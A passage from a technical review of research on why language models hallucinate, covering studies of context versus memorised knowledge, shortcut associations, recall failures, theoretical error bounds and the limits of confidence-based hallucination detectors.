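Suppose each name in the Varenian finance minister example is a single token. With the article in context, the model gives "Olin" a probability of 0.9 and "Brandt" 0.1, and with random documents these probabilities are reversed. If the names have perpendicular embeddings, E is 0.64. If the model answers "Brandt" either way, E is close to zero, which is correct because the article didn't affect the answer. But if the two names have similar embeddings, with a cosine of 0.8, E is only 0.13 even though the article changed the answer. The score could therefore understate context use when the article replaces one name with a similar one.

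LUMINA's memory score measures how late in the layers the chosen token becomes probable, on the theory that the later this happens, the more of its own knowledge the network has added. Yeh and colleagues tested this score and the context score on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. As they had predicted, the context score was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The memory score was higher without documents, and higher for text written from structured data than for summaries.

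All these differences were highly significant, but with more than 65,000 tokens even a small average difference would be. The memory score could also reflect difficulty rather than recall, because a question is harder without its documents and the model may decide later on harder questions. The scores are probably more useful for comparing many responses than for explaining a single one.

### Association, grounding and the right answer

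Bhatia and colleagues describe a competition between an associative pathway, which follows strong co-occurrences, and a contextual pathway, which works from the prompt. They also try to identify when the wrong pathway prevails. In an example with an ambiguous word, the wrong "money" sense began to compete with the correct "river" sense at layer 15 of Qwen 3 and later overtook it. The error had become stable by layer 28, which they call the commitment layer.

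To measure the balance, Bhatia and colleagues divide the strength of the correct associations by the strength of all active ones. This ratio correlated with the hallucination rate at −0.863. The correlation is less informative than it seems because the ratio comes from the final layer, where the answer is nearly determined. A model whose correct associations are weak at that point will usually answer wrongly, almost by definition. Bhatia and colleagues also associate feed-forward blocks with the associative pathway and attention with the contextual one, but the experiments on capitals found attention heads on both sides.

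In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signals in questions about tables and graphs, which they converted into lists of short statements. They put 5,000 questions about films to Llama 2 7B, along with the statements needed to answer each one. They measured how strongly attention was concentrated on the statements that directly link the question to the answer. They also measured grounding, their term for how similar the model's internal state was to the supporting statements. They then split the responses at the median of each measure.

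| Attention to the direct link | Grounding | Errors, one-step graph questions | Errors, two-step graph questions | Errors, table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated | Strong | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| More concentrated | Strong | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Less concentrated | Weak | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| More concentrated | Weak | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Li and colleagues interpret concentrated attention as reliance on a shortcut. This is doubtful for one-step questions, because the statement linking the question to the answer is the evidence, so a careful reader would focus on it too. Among weakly grounded responses to those questions, concentrated attention was associated with fewer errors, though on two-step questions it was associated with many more.

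Strong grounding is more consistently associated with fewer errors, but only weakly. The correlation between grounding and correctness on one-step questions was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. This relationship also does not single out the feed-forward blocks, although the paper concludes that it does. Li and colleagues took the internal state from the running sum near the end of the network, where the contributions of attention and feed-forward blocks are already mixed. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

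### Path reuse and path compression during training

All these studies examine finished models. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, followed small networks through training, using graphs in place of facts. A node might stand for a person and a link for a relation. The model has to give a path from one node to another. In some questions the prompt lists the links the model may use, and in others the model has to rely on links it has memorised.

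The first graph had 10 nodes. Dai and colleagues drew 225,808 smaller graphs from it, each containing only some of its links. They then built nearly 4 million training examples, each with one of these smaller graphs in the prompt. They counted a path as existing if its links were in the full graph, and as faithful only if those links were also in the prompt.

Early in training, many of the paths the model produced existed but were not faithful to the prompt. For example, if the prompt says that John is linked to Kim and Kim to Scott, but the model has learned from other examples that John is linked directly to Scott, it answers with the direct link. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse, and it is a small-scale case of parametric knowledge bias. With 20% of the examples, the model later learned to follow the prompt, though some errors remained. With 0.1%, or about 4,000 examples, further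 training did not solve the problem, even as the loss kept falling.

Path compression appeared later, in questions that didn't include a list of links. The graphs for these questions had 1,000 nodes grouped into communities, with many links within each community and few between communities. The table shows the share of paths that contained only real links, averaged over three runs.

| Communities | Chance of a link inside / between communities | After 1 pass | After 7 passes | After 49 passes |
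|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.3 / 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

As accuracy fell, the models increasingly skipped intermediate nodes. The most common error was treating a node three links away as a neighbour, often when the two nodes were in different communities. Adding layers did not prevent these errors, and models based on the Llama 2, Qwen2 and Mixtral architectures all made them.

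Dai and colleagues explain the jumps by co-occurrence. Nodes two links apart often appear in the same training path, so the model may give weight to the pair as well as to each real link. If λ₁ is the weight on single links and λ₂ the weight on two-link connections, the model prefers the jump when

λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / (the sum of 1/d over all nodes in between),

where d is the number of outgoing links of each such node. If Kim is the only person between John and Scott and has five outgoing links, λ₂ must be more than five times λ₁. If Scott is Kim's only outgoing link, λ₂ only has to exceed λ₁. And if four people connect John to Scott, with two outgoing links each, half of λ₁ is enough.

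This fits the finding that the models tended to skip nodes with few links. It does not explain the timing, because nothing in the formula changes during training. To explain it, the weights would have to shift towards longer connections, but Dai and colleagues assume the mixture of weights instead of deriving it from the network. They also write that the jumps land on nodes with many links, but in their example those nodes ended up only 0.025 standard deviations above the average.

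To get closer to ordinary language, the researchers had a Gemini model turn paths through a graph of 500 invented people into short stories, and trained new models on the stories. The chains of names these models generated were most complete early in training, then became shorter even though the loss was already low. A small model trained on real documents showed the same pattern. But a story can leave someone out without claiming that the people on either side are directly connected, so a missing name is not always a false statement.

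Path compression lowers accuracy late in training, whereas the errors in the overshadowing experiments of Huang, Yan and colleagues disappeared with more training. Both results come from small models that saw the same data many times. In the graph experiments, accuracy was still rising or stable after seven passes through the data, so a commercial model that sees most of its text only a few times may never reach the later decline. Path reuse is more likely than path compression to matter in commercial models, because it arises when examples that require following the prompt are scarce.

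## Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Dai and colleagues built their own training data, so they knew which links their networks had been trained on. Outsiders have no such record for a commercial model, so they cannot easily tell whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. This matters because more training text would help mainly with missing facts.

### Two scientists and one decisive statement

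In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description is of a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics, which fits both men, but who did not formulate the theory of special relativity, which rules out Einstein. The researchers think a model may still answer "Albert Einstein" because training text links special relativity so closely to his name. OLMo made a similar mistake in the overshadowing experiments.

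To measure how often this happens, Hu and colleagues built a closed-book test called TrapQA. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about scientists:

1. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, listing occupations, awards, education and so on, and picked out the pairs with the most similar profiles.
2. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists and one decisive statement that rules out one of them. ChatGPT then filtered out faulty questions.
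3. In separate conversations, they asked each model two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about the decisive fact.

One description fits both Edward Witten and Einstein except for the detail that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which rules out Einstein. The probes are two separate questions about whether each man received the prize. A model that answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein apparently has the facts but has not used them.

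The table shows results for four models, each tested with less and with more thinking, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The last column corrects for lucky guesses, as explained below.

| Model | Thinking | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both probes right | The same share, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
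| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0.00% | 36.26% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 0.00% | 45.31% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 0.00% | 78.08% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 0.00% | 80.43% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0.00% | 57.56% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0.00% | 53.00% | 11% |

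More thinking greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek, barely reduced them for GPT-5.2 and slightly increased them for Gemini. Gemini's low error rates should be treated with some caution because it helped write the questions. The models tested are from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones exist.

### What the probes can show

Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors are not simply due to missing facts. Claude at low thinking answered both probes correctly in 424 of its 699 errors. But the probes are yes-or-no questions, so a model that knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at random will get both right half the time. For every error with exactly one right probe, we should then expect about one more in which both probes were right but the model knew only one fact.

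Claude had exactly one probe right in 266 errors and neither right in 9. If it tossed a coin for every fact it did not know, the number of errors in which it really knew both facts would be 424 − 266 + 9 = 167, or 24% of the total. (The 9 is added because some of the 266 come from guessing on both probes.)

This correction is probably too strong. For Claude at high thinking it gives 66 − 107 + 9, which is less than zero, so the table shows 0%. Models that don't know a fact may also favor one answer instead of guessing at random. The right answer is always "yes" to one probe and "no" to the other, so a model that answers "no" to both gets exactly one right and never gets both right by luck. Claude at low thinking answered "no" to both in 73% of the cases with one right probe. The true shares presumably lie between the last two columns. This range is wide for every model except Gemini, which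 made few errors.

Knowing the facts did help. Claude at low thinking chose the wrong scientist in 19% of the questions for which it answered both probes correctly and in 40% of the others.

The models can follow the decisive statement when both profiles are in the prompt, which does not fit easily with the theory. If the link between Einstein and relativity were strong enough to override that statement, it should still do so with the profiles there, because they do not weaken the link. The models seem to have difficulty retrieving the facts while comparing two people.

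The format may also contribute. The prompt requires the model to choose one of two names, with no option to say it is unsure, so a model that remembers only half of what it needs has to guess.

### Driving to the car wash

In the other part of TrapQA, the prompt contains the condition that decides the answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

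They wrote 500 two-option questions of this kind with GPT's help, starting from common word associations. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model must choose whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. DeepSeek without reasoning answered 36.4% of the questions incorrectly, Claude 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

These errors are better evidence of misused knowledge than the ones about scientists. A model that can describe how a trailer brake works surely knows enough to infer that nobody can test one that isn't there. Some of the expected answers are disputable, though. For a message to a lighting operator during a live show, the test accepts a text over the headset system but not a tap on the shoulder. And telling someone to walk to a car wash is bad advice rather than a false statement, so it is not clearly a hallucination.

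### The key-task model

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a latent key-task model, a simplified account of how a prompt leads to an answer. In this account, the language model selects a key, which is a striking feature of the prompt. The key brings up a task, such as a relation between two things, and the task produces the answer. The researchers did not observe these steps inside a network.

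In the car-wash question, the key "50 metres" brings up the choice between walking and driving a short distance, while the key "car wash" brings up the need to have the car there. Choosing the wrong key is key-selection bias. In the Einstein question, the model may choose the right key but retrieve the wrong relation, which is task-retrieval bias. The two biases are hard to separate in practice, because the paper also explains the Einstein error as the model choosing one key over another.

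The main theorem compares the chances of the shortcut answer y_s and the correct answer y*, given a prompt z:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

Here k is a key, t is a task, and π(k, t) is how often they occur together in the training text. The second fraction compares how reliably each pair leads to its own answer. If the shortcut pair is 20 times as frequent and both pairs are equally reliable, the model favours the wrong answer by 20 to 1.

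Much of this result comes from the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates. The decisive statement then has no effect by definition, so the theorem can't show that frequency overpowers it. The test results suggest that the assumption is usually false. The two scientists in each pair are very similar, so a model that ignored the decisive statement should be right about half the time, but the models answered 63 to 97.5% of the questions correctly.

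Hu and colleagues intend the assumption for candidates that seldom appear together in training text, and they also prove a weaker version of the theorem without it. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each pair by a factor of at most B, the shortcut is sure to win only if it is more than B² times as frequent. With B = 10, it must be more than 100 times as frequent, and a shortcut that is 20 times as frequent may well lose. The theorem therefore describes how such an error could happen but does not predict how often.

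### Fame and the wrong scientist

Hu and colleagues found that models went wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if overall frequency decided the answer. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of all questions but in only 45 to 57% of the errors. GPT-5.2 at high thinking had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% when not. Ni and colleagues did find a pull towards famous names for birthplaces, where the models had little other information to use.

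Hu and colleagues propose that the errors come from associations between a particular person and a particular award, institution or role, rather than from fame. They could not count these associations in the training text because the companies do not publish it. Tong and colleagues later tested the idea by asking a model to describe both scientists freely and counting how often it mentioned an attribute the two shared. The model mentioned the attribute more often for one scientist than for the other, as the theory requires. But the gap averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model had answered wrongly and 32 for those it had answered correctly, so uneven associations alone do not explain the errors.

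Missing knowledge may be a simpler explanation for the fame result. A model needs to know something about a scientist to rule them out, and it has probably learned more about famous scientists. The probes support this explanation, since in all eight settings models erred more often when they had failed the probe about the scientist they should have ruled out than when they had failed the probe about the correct scientist. GPT-5.2 at high thinking erred 46% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second.

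Every model failed the same ten questions in every setting. Independent errors would almost never overlap this much, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share shortcuts. Shared gaps in knowledge would produce the same result, as would a profile that omits a university or an award.

### Known answers that a new prompt changes

Another way to find misused knowledge is to start from questions that a model reliably answers correctly and change only the surrounding prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* to look for errors made with high certainty, which they call CHOKE ("Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence"). Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *HACK*, classifying wrong answers into four types by whether the model knows the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one.

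In the *HACK* experiments, a model answered each question six times, after three solved examples. The researchers counted the answer as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. In some introductions they told the model to be truthful, and others were ordinary requests for help. One described a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the arctic fox after being told to be truthful and accurate.

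With the new prompts, three small models from 2024 gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the known questions. Some of these errors may be due to the examples rather than the wording, because the new prompts contained one solved example instead of three.

The same experiments suggest that errors from missing knowledge were far more common. On TriviaQA, Llama answered 66.0% of the questions correctly every time and never answered 30.6% correctly. With the ordinary requests for help, it gave wrong answers to 5.2% of the questions it knew, or 3.4% of all questions. So only about one in ten of the errors in these two groups was on a question the model had shown it could answer. Across all three models and both sets of questions, this share ranged from about 4% to 10%.

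To check the classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to push it towards true answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should work mainly when the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions classed as known and 5 to 7% on those classed as unknown. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

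The researchers measured certainty in ways such as taking the probability of the answer's first token. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 9 and 43% of the errors on known questions scored above it. Any imperfect measure will place some errors above its threshold, so this range alone does not show that they are a special kind of error.

Simhi and colleagues argue that CHOKE errors are fundamentally distinct because they recur across prompts. In the *HACK* experiments on Natural Questions, for example, Llama's high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% for random selections of its errors. (Overlap is the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either.) This shows that the certainty is not random noise. But if a model's certainty about a question tends to stay the same from one prompt to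 the next, its least certain errors might also recur more than random ones.

Different models also mostly failed on different questions. When two models both knew the answers, the overlap between their errors was only 9 to 16%. If common associations in web text caused most of these errors, we might expect models trained on similar text to share more of them. Neither paper traces the wrong answers to particular associations.

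### Stored but not recalled

A model may have stored a fact even if it never correctly answers a particular question about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the answer appears. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it without the article. For example, if the fact is that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask in different words where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model attempts each question eight times and passes if it is right in more than half of the attempts that can be graded.

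The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, and recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

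The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the others. If it had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know only 66% (0.9⁴), even if the article gave it no help. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The article could also help a capable model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

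The same issue affects Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models store rare facts but struggle to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% from little-read pages and 84.6% from popular ones. But a modest difference on each question would look small under the first rule and large under the second.

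The effect of thinking is better evidence that models store facts they fail to recall. Thinking helped models with built-in reasoning recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions need no calculation or multi-step deduction, so the extra text probably helps the model retrieve stored facts. Multiple-choice results also suggest that the facts are stored. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed (74% against 83%), but when the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

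WikiProfile does not examine which wrong answers the models gave, so it cannot distinguish a failure to recall a fact from an error like the one in the Einstein question, where a stronger association displaced the right answer. Its results suggest that some facts counted as "unknown" in the *HACK* experiments were stored in the models.

### Facts nobody could have learned

Kalai and colleagues offer the strongest argument for missing knowledge. It begins with a simpler problem than answering questions, which is to sort true statements from false ones. Take a collection in which half the statements are true and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. Use the language model itself to sort them, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

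err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is how often the model generates a false statement and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements that are plausible. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the accepted statements occur in the model's output and in the training text, and it should be small after pre-training.

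Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the training text contains no information about these people, the model cannot sort true birthdays from false ones better than chance, and err_sort is 0.5. At least 99.7% minus δ of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. If a model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, at least about 20% of its output will be false. These bounds hold even if every sentence in the training text is true, and they apply to any kind of model that learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text.

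The earlier result about facts seen once is a special case that Kalai and Vempala had already derived in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The number of facts that appear exactly once is commonly used to estimate how many never appear. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many more. The bound is about those missing birthdays and does not mean that a model forgets facts it has seen only once.

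A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. Developers train and choose models to do well on such tests.

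This explains DeepSeek's invented birthdays better than any theory of shortcuts. It may also explain some errors on TrapQA, where a model has to pick a name even if it is unsure. But it does not explain the high-certainty errors on known questions, because a model that is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to say "I don't know", however the answers are scored.

The disagreement with WikiProfile is mostly about which facts to count. A fact in a Wikipedia article often appears on many other pages, so a large model has had several chances to learn it, whereas an ordinary person's birthday may appear once or never. Both accounts can be right, and how much each explains depends on what people ask. Kalai and colleagues do not attribute every error to missing facts. Their inequality sets only a minimum error rate, and they allow for models that learn the wrong rule from sufficient data, which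 could include learning shortcuts.

### Dividing up the errors

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the ClashEval team) tried to separate the causes by writing different questions for each. They tested 24 models on 9,448 questions in four groups, meant to expose missing knowledge, wrong or outdated knowledge, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, which did best overall, had error rates of 6.4%, 13.8%, 19.7% and 15.8%, respectively. GPT-5.2 had 5.6%, 17.8%, 24.7% and 15.4%.

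Each rate comes from its own set of questions, so the rates don't establish that missing knowledge is the least common cause. Easier reasoning problems, for example, would have lowered the third rate. The missing-knowledge group also combines ordinary science questions with questions about private and invented facts, where a model should recognise that it lacks the information. The reasoning questions mostly supply their premises in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model can use what it remembers.

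In *PRISM*, Wu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on worked maths problems. Errors on maths questions fell from 95% to 89%, but errors in the missing-knowledge group rose from 12% to 30%. Thinking before answering may help a model recall facts, but training a small model to reason can make its factual answers worse.

Tong and colleagues instead classified the errors on existing tests, using separate questions to check what the model knew and repeated answers to see how stable it was. They use "context distraction" to mean that the model has the knowledge but something in the prompt leads it to the wrong answer. DROP is a reading test, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

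| Cause | Scientist questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Context distraction | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable answers | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

Tong and colleagues warn that the columns are not strictly comparable because the checks differed between tests. The checks can also miss gaps in a model's knowledge. For a subset of the scientist questions, they had verified that the model knew the facts, but they still attributed 14.6% of the errors in that subset to missing knowledge.

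The TriviaQA column is close to the estimate from the *HACK* experiments, in which up to a tenth of the errors were on known questions. So misused knowledge seems to be a minor cause of errors on ordinary trivia, at least in small models. It is much more common on the scientist questions, but Hu and colleagues designed those to provoke it. Neither estimate applies directly to the largest models, because neither has a separate category for facts that a model has stored but cannot recall. WikiProfile places most of GPT-5.2's errors in that category.

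## Why confidence checks and probes miss these errors

In all these tests, the researchers knew the right answers, but someone who asks a model a real question usually doesn't. That person may rely on a detector, which tries to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

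### What detectors measure

Most detectors use one of four signals:

- Token probability. Perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the answer's n tokens. Entropy is −Σ p log p over all the tokens that could come next, and it is high when the model spreads its probability widely.
- Agreement between repeated answers. A program asks the same question several times and compares the results. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between the answers, while semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.
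- Stated confidence. The model reports how sure it is, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Internal states. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. Researchers train it on answers they have already labelled as right or wrong.

Suppose a model gives "Russian" a probability of 0.6 for Irina Belkov's nationality, "Uruguayan" 0.3 and a third nationality 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats, and ten repeated answers would split about six, three and one. If the surname pattern were stronger and the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.11 nats and nearly all ten answers would be "Russian". Both checks would then make the same wrong answer look more reliable.

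A probe could do better because its training labels concern truth rather than confidence, but it may learn only to detect whether the model has stored something relevant. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's repeated answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong, and its probes predicted these labels accurately. Such probes help when the model lacks a fact. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. In those states, hallucinations driven by spurious associations resembled factual recall. A probe might therefore treat "Russian" for Belkov much like "Paris" for the capital of France.

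Hallucination detectors work moderately well on ordinary questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC on question answering was 0.63 for semantic entropy, 0.68 for stated confidence, 0.76 for perplexity and just over 0.8 for the best methods that use internal states. No family of detectors was best on every task. *HalluScan* (2026) found that 36% of the answers in the most confident eighth were hallucinations, compared with 73% in the least confident eighth.

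### Guesses about invented people

Wang and colleagues used their artificial biographies to measure how a spurious correlation affects detectors. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. As before, ρ is the probability that a person's surname determines an attribute. They trained small networks similar to GPT-2 on text that described 10,000 of these people in 50 wordings each, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people.

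The detection test used questions about the birthplaces of people from the training text and of altered versions of them with new middle names. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Yasmin Howell. The models had learned nothing about the altered people, so a good detector should flag any birthplace given for them.

When ρ was zero, some detectors separated the two groups well. As ρ rose, the AUROC fell for perplexity, two measures of entropy, a score based on attention, and linear probes. At ρ = 0.9, most of them could no longer separate the groups reliably. The models also became more likely, as ρ rose, to give an unknown person the city that usually went with the surname.

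Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on a mixture of web text and reworded biographies. This time, the unknown people were entirely new. In another experiment, they linked the attribute to the wording of the question instead of the surname. Perplexity's AUROC was nearly 1 without this link but fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

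### Nine right guesses in ten

With ρ = 0.9 and 50 possible cities, a guess based on the surname is right about 90% of the time. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 people it has learned about and 1,000 real people it has not learned about. It answers every question about the first group correctly, with confidence spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00. For the second group it guesses from the surname, with confidence spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95. About 902 of these guesses are right and 98 are wrong.

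The guesses are well calibrated, meaning the model's confidence matches how often it is right. But the model has the same kind of evidence for the 98 wrong guesses as for the 902 right ones, so its confidence can't be used to separate them. Across all 2,000 answers, using confidence to detect errors gives an AUROC of about 0.70. If ρ were zero, the model's confidence in its guesses would be around 0.02, nearly all of them would be wrong, and the AUROC would be about 0.99.

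A stricter threshold that rejected every answer with confidence below 0.95 would remove all 98 errors, but also the 902 right guesses and about 500 right answers about people the model knew. It would remove about 14 right answers for each error.

The test by Wang and colleagues instead requires the detector to identify when the model has no record of a person. The altered people do not exist, so no answer about their birthplace can be right. If they were real and followed the same pattern, most of the "hallucinations" at ρ = 0.9 would be true. A detector that estimates the risk of error should assign a lower risk to guesses as they become more reliable, but doing so lowers its score in this test.

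Much of the problem is therefore that these methods are asked to detect something the model hasn't learned. If a model has learned nothing about a person except what the surname suggests, no measurement of the model can reveal whether that person is an exception. Some detectors have acknowledged limits. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which proposes a detector based on the least probable run of words in an answer, acknowledges that uniformly confident errors may require retrieval or verification.

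Still, the demand is sometimes reasonable. A guess that is right nine times in ten may be good enough for a quiz but not for a visa application, where the user needs to know whether the model has any record of the person. The example model's confidence provides some information about this, since it is slightly higher for people the model knows. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even with ρ = 0.9, a detector could separate the two groups perfectly if the model always gave 1.00 for a known fact and 0.90 for a guess. But the correlation narrows the gap in confidence from 0.98 to 0.10, and small variations are then enough to mix the groups.

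### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to refuse when it lacks the answer instead of adding a detector. Wang and colleagues added fine-tuning examples that answered questions about unknown people with "I don't know". They matched the names of the unknown people to those of the known ones, so the models could not learn to refuse certain names. They then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people.

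As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. This happened in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no more resistant. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal training under a strong correlation suppresses knowledge retrieval.

Their more detailed results show that almost all of the lost accuracy came from the models answering "I don't know" about people they had learned about, and hardly any came from wrong answers. Like the detectors, the models could not tell a recorded fact from a good guess, so they refused some of each.

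In this experiment, a surname almost never overrode a stored fact. Each known person appeared in 50 descriptions, and the model trained on the text four times, for about 200 exposures per person. Belkov's nationality, by contrast, is on a single short page. The experiment shows that a correlation can make guesses hard to distinguish from knowledge, but it does not reproduce the case in which a model has seen the right answer and still gives the one the correlation suggests.

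Refusal training also had almost no effect on attributes missing from the refusal examples, even without any correlation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models and tested each one on every attribute separately. The refusal examples covered one attribute for the first model and one more for each subsequent model.

### Why generalising means being confident

The theorem by Wang and colleagues concerns a simpler problem, in which a model predicts whether each case is labelled +1 or −1. In the "correlated region", a visible feature gives the right label 99% of the time. Elsewhere, the label is random, and a model can know it only by memorising the case. The model outputs a number whose sign is its prediction and whose size is its confidence. The best output for a new case has size 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the correlated region and 0 elsewhere. A detector flags every answer whose confidence is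 below a fixed threshold.

They consider three kinds of kernel regression:

- A method that penalises complicated solutions learns the pattern but ignores individual exceptions. It becomes confident about new cases in the correlated region. Elsewhere it is unsure even about cases that were in its training data, so the detector flags facts it has seen.
- A method that only memorises lets each training case influence a tiny neighbourhood. It can be confident about stored cases, but its output is zero for practically every new one. Detecting its guesses is trivial, but the method has learned nothing it can apply to a new case, even in the correlated region.
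- A method that fits every training case exactly can still generalise well under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues consider this the closest to a language model. Its confidence is 1 for stored cases and approaches 0.98 for new ones in the correlated region, so any threshold below 0.98 lets the guesses through.

To predict well on new cases in the correlated region, a model has to output a value close to 0.98 there. The detector uses the size of that output as its measure of confidence, so a model that generalises across the region will also appear confident about cases there that it has never seen.

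With the third method, confidence would eventually be 1 for stored cases and about 0.98 for new ones, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. The theorem does not cover such thresholds. It shows that a strong correlation makes the difference in confidence very small, but the difference need not disappear.

The theorem is also less closely connected to the biographies than the shared symbol ρ suggests. In the theorem, ρ is roughly the share of cases in the correlated region, where the pattern holds 99% of the time regardless of ρ, whereas in the biographies ρ is the strength of the pattern. Wang and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave like kernel regression under certain kinds of training, but ordinary language models may not behave this way. In their small simulation, detection did become harder for neural networks as the correlated region grew.

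### Wikipedia counts in place of ρ

Nobody can set ρ in a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each model every question ten times. They took the most common answer and measured how often the people, places and things in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one).

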